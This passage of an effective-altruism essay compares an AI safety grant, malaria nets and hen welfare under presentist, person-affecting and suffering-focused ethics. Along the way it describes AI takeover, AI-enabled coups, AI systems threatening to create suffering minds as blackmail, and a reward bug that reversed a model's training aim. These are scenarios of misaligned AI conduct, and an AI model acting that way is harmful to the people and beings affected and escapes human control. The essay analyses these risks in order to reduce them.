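Houlden adds the option of a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if wellbeing keeps rising fairly steadily with income, because society will then run the AI for a long time and the small cut in yearly risk adds up.

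### People who would refuse the gamble

Bostrom calls 1,400 years a conservative figure, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But he doesn't estimate the chance that a safe superintelligence would stop ageing, or that its medicine would reach nearly everyone. In his models, a launch leads either to a long, good life or to immediate death. They leave out survival under an AI or a dictator who treats people badly.

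Ordinary medicine might also slow ageing first, so people alive now would lose less by waiting. In Bostrom's model, if AGI were available now with a 50% risk, and death rates before launch had already dropped to those of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that people care about more than their own years of life. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom argues that people's concern for their families roughly cancels out: grandparents want a later, safer launch for their grandchildren, while the young want an earlier one that their parents will live to see. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, and he also cares about future generations.

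A presentist can count people's concern for humanity's survival, because the people who have it are alive. If they value humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own lives, the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 44% to 28%, with a 3% discount. Bostrom has said that he doesn't consider the person-affecting stance correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

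The surgery comparison also fails on who decides, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of the building of advanced AI. Häggström would want consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replies that one can work out how a choice would affect people without settling who should make it.

Häggström worries most that policymakers will act on the paper. Bostrom has replied to critics that 97% is only the risk above which launching immediately no longer raises life expectancy, and that calling it acceptable would be misleading. The formula has a more disturbing implication, however, because Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than certain death for 97% of people, if survivors live 1,400 years in either case. Almost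 everyone would call the second option monstrous, yet it is the better one for anybody who wants humanity to survive. Bostrom responds that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance, even when the expected deaths are equal, and that the lottery produces very unequal outcomes. Both replies appeal to values that his model leaves out.

### Speed, safety spending and the example grants

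A presentist can support the AI grant and still oppose a moratorium. In Bostrom's models, anything that lowers the risk without changing when advanced AI is built makes existing people better off. Faster safety research also shortens the wait that is best for them. If the risk starts at 50%, that wait is 9.4 years when the risk falls by a tenth each year and 3.9 years when it halves each year.

Even small effects on timing matter, however. The AI grant saves 82,000 expected lives, about as many people as die worldwide in half a day. If a successful AI would prevent nearly all ordinary deaths, safety work that delayed it by half a day would allow as many deaths as the grant prevents. But delay can also reduce the risk. If the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, one day of waiting saves about 225,000 expected lives and loses about 150,000, after allowing for the chance that the launch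 fails. Delay saves more lives than it loses in this case, but would not if the risk fell by less than about 7% a year.

Much longer lives greatly increase the value of the AI grant, but a child saved by a bednet may also live to benefit. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of turning out well, everyone alive at that point gains another 1,400 years of life, and the AI grant works by turning a catastrophe into a success.

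| Grant ($100 million each) | Years of life saved, no life extension, launch now | With life extension, launch now | With life extension, launch in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 3.3 million | 115 million | 86 million |
| AI safety, pessimistic | 330,000 | 11.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Malaria nets | 1.2 million | 25 million | 26 million |

With an immediate launch, the AI grant's lead over the nets grows from less than 3 to 1 to about 4.6 to 1. In the pessimistic variant, the nets still come out ahead by more than 2 to 1. With a launch in 20 years, the nets do better relative to the AI grant because they save children, who are more likely than the average person to be alive by then. The hen grant still has almost no value.

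These figures assume that everyone gets the medicine. If only the richest tenth of the world got it, children saved from malaria would mostly miss out, and the nets would save about 1.1 million years of life. The AI grant would save about 14 million, or about 1.4 million in its pessimistic variant, which is still slightly more than the nets.

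## Views that see no loss in extinction itself but still give AI priority

People with person-affecting views can still care about future people. Someone can think nothing is lost if a couple never has a child, yet think it matters a great deal how the couple treats a child they do have. In the same way, someone can be indifferent to whether humanity has descendants but care very much how any descendants live. For that person, the long-run future still matters because of possible trajectory changes, which are lasting changes in how good the future is, given that there is one.

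### How AI could change lives that will exist anyway

Greaves and MacAskill use the term persistent state for a condition the world tends to stay in once it gets there. Extinction is the clearest example, but they also discuss states that still have people in them, such as a world government without rivals or a world shaped by the goals of a superintelligence. Steering the world into a better state with people in it can matter even to someone who sees no gain in extra people. Governments and moral codes have never lasted forever, partly because rulers die, soldiers disobey and rivals invade. But an AI system does not have to die, it can copy its goals exactly into its successors, and a government that polices its country with AI needs far fewer people to cooperate.

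In *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that choices with such lasting effects are likely to arise soon.

An AI takeover also would not necessarily leave an empty world. People might survive under the rule of AI systems, and the systems might have lives that go well or badly. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) to the essays considers it very unlikely, from many moral perspectives, that such a future would have a value of exactly zero. Even human extinction might not leave the future empty. Forethought thinks another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation if humans alone died out, and it gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos if nothing from Earth did.

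Many future beings may be digital minds, computer systems with experiences of their own, though nobody knows whether such systems are possible. If they are, they could greatly outnumber people, since copying software is cheaper than raising a child. Their owners could also profit from ignoring their welfare, as egg producers do with hens. Forethought warns that people might refuse AI systems welfare rights out of self-interest, even if granting them were right in the long term. Most of the hens that the hen grant would help have not hatched, so anyone who thinks the grant does good already accepts that the welfare of beings who don't exist yet matters, and the same principle would make digital minds matter.

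### A worked example, and where it fails

Suppose 100 trillion beings will live in the long run whatever anyone does, and that spending $100 million on the governance of advanced AI raises the chance of a much better future by 1 in a million. The expected gain is 100 million improved lives, 5,000 times the number of lives the grant for nets saves. If each improvement is worth as much as saving a life, the AI spending would match the nets even if it raised the chance by only 1 in 5 billion.

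But large decisions change who is born, so after a few generations almost nobody would exist in both the better future and the worse one. A different government would also build different digital minds. The money would not have improved the lives of the worse future's inhabitants, because they would never have existed if it had been spent. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The example therefore fails on narrow person-affecting views, which count a better life as a gain only if the same individual would otherwise have had a worse one. Wide person-affecting views don't require this, so they still count the gain.

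Misery complicates this. Teruji Thomas, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gave an example in a 2019 talk, *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. The present generation can make a small sacrifice so that three people with excellent lives exist in the future instead of three others with slightly good ones. On a narrow view, the present generation should refuse, since nobody else has a complaint. But if the three others would have slightly bad lives, they do have a complaint about being created, and that complaint can outweigh the sacrifice.

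The table applies this to the worked example. A full, happy life scores 100, a life that is neither good nor bad scores 0, and the better future always scores 100. The gains are in units of one full, happy life.

| View | Gain if lives in the worse future score 40 | Gain if they score −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 60 million | 120 million |
| Wide person-affecting view | 60 million | 120 million |
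| Narrow view that counts future bad lives | None | 20 million |
| Narrow view that ignores all future lives | None | None |

Some philosophers defend the narrow verdict. David Boonin argues that a person may create someone whose life is worth living even when they could instead create someone far better off. Risberg, in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, objects that this argument would equally permit creating someone whose life is not worth living in place of someone with a good life. If Risberg is right, anyone who relies on Boonin's argument falls in the bottom row, where trajectory change has no value.

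### Thomas on the asymmetry under uncertainty

The asymmetry is the claim that we should avoid creating miserable lives but have no duty to create happy ones. It is a single principle, and Thomas found that existing theories built on it offered next to no guidance about risk, which any comparison of causes involves. He proposed three rules that turn a risky choice into a certain one:

1. For each person, only the probability of each pair of results matters, where a pair is what they would get under one option and what they would get under the other. If a coin decides between two pairs, it makes no difference which pair goes with heads.
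2. Within each possible state of the world, only the number of people facing each pair matters, and their names do not.
3. Multiplying everyone by the same number, with the same interests at stake, changes nothing.

Thomas proved that if you accept all three, your view of what to do when nothing is uncertain determines what you must do under risk. For example, if you maximise total wellbeing when outcomes are certain, you must maximise expected total wellbeing in risky cases.

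He then applied the rules to what he thinks is probably the most popular kind of view. It is wide, and it is also "hard", meaning that we should not create extra happy people if that makes people who will exist anyway worse off. To compare a larger population with a smaller one, this view adds up three things: the change in wellbeing for people who exist in both; the difference in wellbeing between the remaining people in each, counting only as many from the larger population as the smaller one has; and the wellbeing of the surplus people, but only if their lives are bad. When outcomes are uncertain, it uses expected numbers and expected totals.

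On this view, the governance spending in the worked example keeps its full value, because the two futures have the same number of people. The AI grant's value comes only from saving 82,000 people alive today, because the billion future people it adds are surplus and have good lives.

The AI grant can count as a large loss if the surplus people's lives are worse than average. It seems natural to divide the future people's wellbeing between the surplus and the rest in proportion to their numbers, but then a less happy surplus lowers the figure for everyone. If the futures the grant rescues are a tenth worse than the others, adding a billion people from them counts as a loss equal to 100 million lives, far more than the 82,000 lives saved. If those futures are a tenth better, adding the same people counts as a gain of the same size. So a donor who doesn't care whether humanity survives would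 still need to know which kinds of world the grant saves.

Thomas is not convinced by another worry about the asymmetry, that its supporters ought to welcome extinction because any long future will include some miserable lives and nobody has a complaint about never having existed. He borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The good lives in the future may not require us to bring it about, but they can justify doing so despite the bad ones.

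### Thornley's objections

Elliott Thornley, who wrote with Carl Shulman on what governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, thinks no person-affecting view is defensible. His paper *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* begins with narrow views. Suppose you can create either Amy with a life worth 1 or Bobby with a life worth 100. Narrow views permit either choice. Now add a third option, creating both with lives worth 10 each. If you may still create only Amy, you may give her a life worth 1 when she could have had one worth 10 and Bobby's life would also have been good. If you may create both, you may lower Bobby's life from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life, which even the total view forbids. If you may create only Bobby, then adding an option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create only Amy.

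Thornley compares this last result to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he learned there was also cherry. A defender can reply that the new option matters because it shows Amy could have had a better life, but switching to Bobby doesn't benefit Amy, because she then never exists.

Wide views avoid this problem because they imply that you should create Bobby from the start. Thornley objects to these views with a case involving two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, with a life worth 1, and pulling the right one prevents the creation of Bobby, whose life would be worth 100. On any person-affecting view, each pull is permissible by itself, because nobody has a duty to create a happy person or to refrain from doing so. But if someone ties the levers together, the only options are creating Amy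 or creating Bobby, and wide views imply that pulling both is wrong. It seems absurd that tying the levers together could make pulling both wrong.

Alternatively, one could say that pulling the left lever makes it wrong to pull the right one later. But then, before you could advise a friend on whether to have a baby, you would need to know about every child they have had or decided not to have. Some decision theorists do think people should adopt a plan and stick to it, so past choices can sometimes matter. Thornley replies that once Amy exists, creating Bobby can do nothing for her, so it is hard to see for whose sake the earlier choice would create a duty.

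The worked example avoids the worst of this problem because it treats the future as one choice between two populations of equal size, as when the levers are tied together. In reality, people make many separate decisions, some about whether there will be future generations and others about how those generations live. Defenders of wide views still need a rule for combining these decisions.

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* raises another objection to such views. In its example, Anna can live a life worth 80 and then die. Alternatively, after she has lived a stretch worth 70, surgeons can split her brain and put each half in an exact copy of her body, so that two people continue from her, each with a further life worth 100. If these two count as extra people, their happiness gives no reason for the operation, and on a hard view the operation is wrong. Yet it looks better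 for Anna, the only person who exists either way. Surviving through one half would be good for her, and it is odd to count surviving through both as a failure.

If the two people who result from a split don't count as extra people, person-affecting views lose some of their appeal. Creating happy branches of existing people becomes a duty. With enough splitting, so does replacing a small number of wonderful lives with an enormous number that are barely worth living, the implication that critics of the total view dislike. One can reply that Anna benefits from being split, whereas a stranger gains nothing from being created. Thornley answers that it would still be strange to have a duty to split one happy person rather than relieve another's suffering. On whether people today should make huge sacrifices for a tiny chance of happy branches in the far future, he admits he has no further argument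 and says only that the two cases seem equally implausible to him.

Software is routinely copied, while brain-splitting remains hypothetical for humans. If digital minds are possible, people with person-affecting views will have to decide whether a copy is an extra individual before they can say what it and its makers owe each other.

Thornley also repeats a referee's case, in which there will be future generations only if you put up with the small pain of scratching your finger. On a hard view, if only wellbeing counts, you ought not to scratch it, however many wonderful lives depend on your doing so. Simon Knutsson distrusts this kind of evidence. He discusses a similar case, in which a group's language and a stretch of nature vanish if the group has no children. He points out that this example brings in feelings about beauty and cultural loss, which have nothing to do with whether creating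 happy people is good.

These objections challenge the ethics but don't move AI far down the ranking. If Thornley is right and views closer to the total view are true, preventing extinction regains much of its value, and he concludes that governments and individuals should do more to prevent it. If wide views withstand the objections, the priority shifts to AI's effects on the quality of the future.

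### Survival against flourishing

MacAskill's essays compare these two priorities, assuming that both matter. He treats the expected value of the long-run future as the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe that leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing is how good the future will be if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future, which he places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

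He puts Surviving this century at over 80% and Flourishing at under 10%. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, eliminating all the risk to survival adds 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best future. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as eliminating the risk.

The ratio depends heavily on guesses. Forethought reports a range from 1.9 (Surviving at 65%, Flourishing at 50%) to 9,801 (Surviving at 99%, Flourishing at 1%), and leans towards about 100. It also argues that the usual method overrates survival, because a world that needs rescuing is probably in bad shape in other ways. In its illustration, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and 19% of the best possible value, or badly run, with a 38% risk and 1% of the value. A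 donor who learns that their grant prevented a catastrophe can be 95% sure that the world is badly run. The expected value of the future they saved is then 1.9% of the best possible, compared with an average of 10% across the two kinds of world. On Thomas's rule, that would count against the AI grant.

Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but it is far less confident that such work can succeed. So MacAskill claims only that the two have roughly similar priority.

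Someone with a wide view can't simply adopt these estimates. They would discount most of the value of survival, which strengthens the case for flourishing. But a future can fall short of the best because its inhabitants live badly or because there are too few of them, and on a wide view only the first is a loss. If the best feasible future is ten times better than the likely one only because it contains ten times as many happy beings, there is no loss on a wide view. MacAskill's 10% therefore can't be used to estimate how much there is to gain on a wide view without some judgment about why the future would fall short.

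The Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum for people who compare causes, spent a week on the essays in April 2026 (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one commenter argued that future humans will differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. That would put Flourishing near zero and leave plenty of room for improvement, but it would undercut the assumption that survival is good. Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, replied that the essays left out futures worse than nothing to keep the argument focused and that he doesn't consider such futures very unlikely.

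### Which AI work gains and which loses

A donor with a wide view would favour work that affects who controls advanced AI and what it aims at. Forethought names AI-enabled military coups as a neglected danger, since many people worry about autocracy but few study how AI could help a small group seize power. MacAskill wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from people, and also to have good, reflective values of their own. He proposes work on the rights of AI systems and on rules for settling space, and suggests making early commitments explicitly temporary so that no generation fixes its values for all later ones. One way he lists to keep options open is to slow the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Bostrom's presentist objection to delay matters less here, because the people who die waiting are few compared with those who live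 afterwards.

Refuges that would let a few thousand survivors repopulate the Earth lose nearly all their value on a wide view. The value of research on aligning AI with human intentions depends on what would follow if alignment failed. If the result would be an empty planet, the research gets credit only for saving people from being killed. It gets full credit for improving the lives of trillions of beings if they would otherwise live under an AI with bad goals. The estimate for the example AI grant includes only the people saved from being killed, so the grant keeps its presentist ranking relative to nets until someone estimates the value of those better lives.

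On a narrow view that counts bad lives, a donor would keep funding work to prevent misery, such as protecting digital minds from abuse, but stop funding efforts to turn a decent future into an excellent one. Thomas makes a similar point about the asymmetry in general, and expects very many views to support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

### Can anyone predict such effects?

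Most attempts to shape the distant future have probably left no trace. Thorstad (2021) suggests in *The scope of longtermism* that effects on the far future may determine which option is best in fewer choices than longtermists suppose. The worked example assumes that an improvement made this century lasts for 10,000 centuries of 10 billion beings each. If each century instead brings a 1% chance that an upheaval ends the improvement, it lasts about 100 centuries on average and reaches a trillion beings. The 1-in-a-million chance is then worth a million improved lives. If the chance of upheaval is 50% per century, the improvement lasts two centuries on average and the expected gain is 20,000 lives, the same as from the nets.

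Timing lowers the estimate further. Forethought notes that a field such as AI safety took years to grow, so new work on flourishing looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away. Some problems, such as governing deep space, would arise only after AI systems were doing much of the thinking, so early work on them is more likely to be irrelevant. Forethought accepts that this can justify a large discount, but even a 90% discount would leave 10 million of the original 100 million improved lives.

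Uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm weakens the case for it more than uncertainty about the size of its effect. Giving AI systems legal rights might spare trillions of digital minds from mistreatment, or it might help a hostile system gain power. If a grant has a 1-in-a-million chance of making the future much better and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of making it worse by the same amount, the expected gain falls from 100 million lives to 10 million. A donor who can't tell which chance is larger has no reason to expect any gain. The bed net grant also changes who lives in later centuries, in ways nobody can foresee, but the 20,000 lives it saves don't depend on those changes.

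## Giving priority to suffering: AI risks against animal and human suffering today

On the narrow person-affecting view that counts bad lives, the only long-run gain left was preventing misery. People with suffering-focused views reach a similar conclusion because they give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Most of them apply this priority to everyone, including people who already exist.

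### How much more suffering counts

The mildest suffering-focused views put suffering and happiness on one scale but give suffering more weight, so a day of agony might need a hundred days of joy to balance it. Other people hold that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it, although happiness can still make up for a headache.

The most extreme view is that happiness has no value of its own. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, connect this idea with Epicurus and Buddhism. On this view, pleasure matters because it takes our minds off thirst, worry, boredom and longing. Someone untroubled, absorbed in music or deep in meditation, is already as well off as a person can be.

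The value of the AI grant depends heavily on how much priority suffering gets. On the total view, the grant adds an expected billion future lives. Suppose 1% of them are as miserable as the rest are happy, so the grant adds 990 million happy lives and 10 million miserable ones. If fewer than 99 happy lives can make up for one miserable life, the grant is still a gain. If it takes 1,000, the grant is a loss equal to about 9 billion happy lives. If no number of happy lives is enough, the grant is a loss. This calculation assumes that extinction would leave nothing behind, which is doubtful if AI causes it.

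The asymmetry gives similar results for future people, but it does not imply that suffering matters more than happiness among people alive today.

### Objections to these views

One reason to want more than an exchange rate between suffering and happiness is what critics of the total view call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a large world of people with wonderful lives and no suffering is worse than a world in which billions of people are tortured all their lives, provided the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. If suffering counts a hundred times as much, the second world only needs about a hundred times as many of these people to be better. A view on which nothing can make up for the torture avoids this conclusion.

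A threshold of this kind is hard to defend. A series of pains could run from torture to a stubbed toe, each slightly milder than the one before. A week of any pain in the series seems less bad than a thousand weeks of the next one. If so, enough stubbed toes are worse than a week of torture. To keep the threshold, its defenders must pick a point in the series where the longer, milder pain is no longer worse, and any point will look arbitrary.

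The threshold also leads to strange choices under risk, ranking a mediocre world without torture above a nearly perfect one with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single case of torture. Defenders reply that the total view has the same problem in reverse, because it can rank a world of agony with a tiny chance of enough bliss above a world that is certain to be happy.

Another objection is that we undervalue a trillion happy lives because nobody can picture that many. Suffering-focused philosophers answer that evolution has biased us toward overvaluing life, since a species that thought life wasn't worth the pain would have left few descendants.

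Human feelings today may also be a poor guide to what future minds could feel. Research that Sotala and Gloor review suggests that most people never fully recover their wellbeing after disability or widowhood, while the lift from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely, but this is evidence about human brains. If technology could create joy as intense as the worst agony, some people who now accept a high exchange rate between happiness and suffering would have a reason to lower it. People who think happiness has no value of its own would not change their minds, because a person who never exists does not miss the joy.

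### What an s-risk is

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than has ever existed. Sotala and Gloor start from the idea of a fate worse than death. In a 2016 study they cite, most hospital patients with severe illnesses thought it would be worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. Similarly, a civilisation might survive in a state worse than extinction.

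An s-risk can occur even in a future that goes well for most people. If 99% of a galaxy's inhabitants flourish and 1% live in agony, the agony could exceed all the suffering in Earth's history, even though this future would be wonderful on the total view. Sotala and Gloor also describe futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. Classical utilitarians, who hold the total view and weigh happiness and suffering equally, could accept such a period if it were needed for a much happier era later, but not if unhappy lives still outnumbered happy ones among all the lives that will ever exist.

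DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines s-risks as risks of suffering that is significant on a cosmic scale. It sorts them by cause. Some would be side effects of pursuing other goals, some would be deliberate, and some would come from nature, as when animals on other planets starve and nobody helps them.

### How AI could cause suffering on this scale

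A powerful AI that doesn't care about suffering might cause it because it is useful. Pain evolved because it steers behaviour, and an AI that builds millions of worker systems might use pain to steer them too, if digital minds can feel anything. Sotala and Gloor add, from psychology, that negative emotions push an animal towards one specific response, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers would have a use for negative emotions but might have little use for positive ones. A powerful AI might also run detailed simulations of people or of evolution for research, and the simulated creatures could suffer as real ones do.

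AI systems in conflict could use suffering as a weapon. If one system cares about suffering and another doesn't, the second can threaten to create huge numbers of miserable minds unless the first gives up resources. The first may refuse because giving in would invite more threats, and the second may then carry out the threat to show that its threats are serious. Both would end up worse off than if they had struck a deal, as the two sides in a human war often do.

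Human cruelty is a third source. DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation tend to occur together, so people who enjoy causing pain may be unusually good at gaining power. A dictator with advanced AI could keep power indefinitely. He would not need to be a sadist to inflict suffering, since many people believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and technology could extend a punishment for thousands of years.

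Finally, an AI could cause suffering because its goals are almost right. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal would not aim to increase it. An AI trained to promote happiness and reduce suffering is riskier, because a small error could reverse its aim. In a harmless example from 2019 that DiGiovanni reports, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug trained it to produce as much of that text as possible. An AI with a flawed idea of happiness could also cause suffering by filling space with minds that it wrongly classifies as happy.

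All of this is speculative. DiGiovanni acknowledges that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents will have goals other than causing pain. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument that people are lazy rather than evil. On this view, factory farms exist because they are a cheap way to make meat, and they will close if meat grown from cells becomes cheaper. But its author accepts that the desire for efficiency could also produce simulated game worlds whose characters can feel what players do to them.

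### How AI could prevent it

Some of the dangers Sotala and Gloor describe could arise without a badly designed AI. If anxious workers are more productive than contented ones, competition could fill the economy with anxious workers, even though nobody wants that result. An arms race can similarly leave all rivals worse off. A superintelligence that controlled the world and cared about suffering could stop both.

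An AI that cared about suffering could choose gentler means to its own ends, such as less detailed simulations or worker systems that feel no pain, even if they were less efficient. An indifferent AI would not accept even a tiny loss of efficiency. Sotala and Gloor therefore expect ordinary alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals people want them to have, to reduce s-risks as well.

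### Why preventing extinction can look neutral or bad

In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) borrows a lottery comparison. Preventing extinction buys humanity more tickets, some of which lead to vast suffering, while reducing s-risks improves the tickets it already holds. For someone who gives suffering strong priority, a longer and larger future is a gain only if it is also likely to be much kinder than the alternatives.

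If a catastrophe that didn't involve AI, such as an engineered pandemic, killed everyone, no space settlement would follow unless another species or aliens took humanity's place. If the probability of such a replacement is p, human survival reduces expected suffering only if the replacements' future would contain more than 1/p times as much suffering as ours. Forethought gave about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nothing from Earth did. At those odds, the aliens would have to cause more than twice as much suffering as people would, and nobody has good evidence on whether they would.

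Most pandemics and nuclear wars would leave survivors, which makes the calculation less bleak. Suppose the survivors rebuild nine times out of ten. Preventing the catastrophe then raises the chance of an advanced civilisation from 90% to 100%, but it also avoids the hardship and conflict of rebuilding, which could leave people crueller or more divided. If a rebuilt civilisation would be more than about 11% likelier to cause vast suffering than one that never went through the catastrophe, prevention reduces expected suffering. That could easily be true or false, so someone with these views has little reason either to prioritise such work or to oppose it.

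A common reply is that if humanity survives, our descendants will understand ethics better than we do, and they can act to reduce suffering if they decide it matters most. DiGiovanni answers that futures with vast suffering tend to be those in which human values no longer control what happens. A society of careful, compassionate philosophers would avoid most s-risks anyway, so it needs extra help least.

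### Why these writers oppose causing extinction

Writers who want to reduce s-risks firmly deny that ending humanity would be good, even if a longer future might be bad. Ajantaival describes the work he supports as "non-extinctionist". A person can think that creating happy people has no value and still think it terrible to kill people who want to live.

There are also practical reasons against an attack. It would more likely wreck civilisation than end it, and the survivors might build a worse one. It would also discredit everyone who cares about suffering. Sotala and Gloor argue that when reducing suffering conflicts with preventing extinction, it is better to look for work that serves one goal without harming the other than to risk a fight between people with different values. In DiGiovanni's milder example, one group lobbies against space exploration while another lobbies for it. Their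 efforts cancel out, and both would do better to agree on making it safer.

Finally, nobody should be so certain of a disputed moral view that they would kill 8.2 billion people on the strength of it.

### How much alignment work still helps

Unlike a pandemic, an AI that killed everyone could go on to settle space in pursuit of its own goals and create suffering minds along the way. Safety work that prevents this can reduce suffering even though it also prevents extinction, so the example AI grant may improve the future on these views, while an equivalent pandemic grant may not.

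Alignment research could increase expected suffering by making a near miss more likely. Suppose a research programme lowers the probability of an indifferent AI by 10 percentage points, and raises the probability of an AI that prevents suffering entirely by nine points and of a near miss by one. The programme lowers expected suffering only if the near miss causes less than ten times as much suffering as the indifferent AI. An AI that maximises misery could easily cause a thousand times as much. But most near misses would be much milder than that, and an AI that is slightly careless about insect-like minds might cause less suffering than an indifferent one.

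DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks. It risks near misses, and it could give a malevolent ruler a more obedient tool. An AI with typical human values might also fill planets with wildlife because people love nature, while ignoring the animals that starve.

More targeted research avoids some of these problems:

- Sotala and Gloor suggest fallback goals, which take over if an AI's main goal fails a safety check. A modest goal, such as keeping the world stable while people think, would be safer than an ambitious one. It should not be a goal of reducing suffering, since rival systems could then use suffering to blackmail the AI.
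- They also discuss a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to avoid giving an early AI a full description of human values. If the description isn't there, no bug can reverse it.
- DiGiovanni favours research on cooperation between AI systems, which could make destructive conflict less likely, whether or not the systems share human values.

A donor with suffering-focused views would therefore spend money on AI differently from a longtermist who holds the total view, although some projects, such as slowing arms races between AI developers, would appeal to both.

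### A break-even figure against the hen grant

The hen grant is now a serious candidate for the money, because it reduces suffering that is happening today. It spares hens 1 billion years in cages. Suppose $100 million spent on targeted AI research lowers the probability of an s-risk by 1 in 10 million. The research prevents as much expected suffering as the hen grant if the suffering at stake equals 10 quadrillion hen-years in cages (1 billion × 10 million).

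According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in the 1970s to about 70 billion in 2020. Chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks, and laying hens, pigs and cattle live longer. If the average lifespan is four months, roughly 23 billion farmed land animals are alive at any moment. Farming at this scale would take more than 400,000 years to reach 10 quadrillion animal-years.

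The table shows how much the AI research would need to reduce risk for different outcomes, if a year of any being's severe suffering counts the same as a hen's year in a cage.

| Outcome the research makes less likely | Suffering at stake, in hen-years | Cut in risk that matches the hen grant |
|---|---|---|
| Farming stays as it is for another 1,000 years | 23 trillion | 1 in 23,000 |
| 1% of 100 trillion future people on Earth suffer severely all their lives | 100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
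| All 100 trillion of them do | 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10 million |
| One in a million of the minds around a single star suffers for a year | 10 quintillion | 1 in 10 billion |

The last row uses Nick Bostrom's estimate, quoted by Sotala and Gloor, that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds suffered for a year, the total would reach 10 quadrillion hen-years. So an s-risk that involves space and digital minds passes the threshold easily, but one confined to people on Earth barely reaches it unless nearly everybody suffers.

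The equal weights favour the hens. Rethink Priorities' mean estimate gave hens a welfare range of 0.29, which would make a year of the worst human suffering equal to about 3.4 years of the worst hen suffering. At 0.01, the bottom of its alternative range, the ratio is 100 to 1, and the second row of the table matches the third. Hens outside cages also still suffer. If moving a hen out of a cage removes half of its suffering, each hen-year in the grant is worth half as much, and the suffering at stake needs to be only 5 quadrillion hen-years.

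On views with a threshold beyond which no happiness can outweigh suffering, the comparison can depend entirely on whether a caged hen's misery passes it. If it doesn't, preventing a single case of torture takes priority over the whole hen grant. If it does, the hens' suffering is weighed by the same standard as that of the victims of an s-risk.

### Severe human suffering today

Judged by suffering, the net grant does less well than the hen grant. Worldwide, there are about 400 cases of malaria for every death, so nets that prevent 20,000 deaths might also prevent 8 million illnesses. If each illness lasts a week, the nets prevent about 150,000 years of illness. If each death would also have left five people in deep grief for two years, the nets prevent another 200,000 years of grief. The net grant would match the hen grant only if a year of this illness or grief counted as much as nearly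 3,000 hen-years in cages. On the most extreme suffering-focused view, whatever a rescued child suffers later in life also counts against the nets.

Work aimed directly at severe pain could do better. If a pain relief programme could prevent a year of agony for a hypothetical $100, $100 million would prevent 1 million such years, and each would need to count as much as 1,000 hen-years to match the benefit to hens. The choice between helping people and helping hens therefore depends on how intense a hen's suffering is as much as on the cost of relieving it.

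The scale of human need is also hard to measure. Sotala and Gloor quote a World Food Programme figure of 795 million hungry people, published in 2017. Hunger statistics include many people who suffer moderately and leave out others who suffer extremely, such as well-fed patients dying of cancer without morphine. They are therefore a poor substitute for a count of people in agony, which is what a donor who only cares about suffering above a threshold needs.

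### The case for putting the future first

The main argument for s-risk work rests on the size of the future. If today's world stays roughly as it is, all known suffering will remain on one planet. DiGiovanni argues that moving the future from a terrible outcome to an ordinary one would prevent far more suffering than moving it from an ordinary outcome to a perfect one. Many familiar causes of suffering, such as disease and poverty, may also decline without extra help from today's donors, since future people will want to reduce them and be able to.

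S-risks are also neglected compared with other long-term dangers, so the best opportunities to reduce them are less likely to have been taken. Preventing the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving the best ones. A perfect future needs many things to go right at once, but a training method that stops an AI from becoming spiteful could help even if nobody solves alignment.

Lock-in makes the problem urgent, because an AI that gained control could keep its goals indefinitely. DiGiovanni thinks this partly answers the worry that nobody can predict the distant future. People only need to understand the next few decades well enough to prevent lock-in, although they still have to work out which lasting conditions would lead to vast suffering.

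### The case for putting the present first

Hens are kept in cages today, and they are almost certainly unhappy there. Campaigners can check whether a company has kept its promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens and change their approach if it hasn't, but nobody can check whether a paper on bargaining between AI systems has made a disaster less likely.

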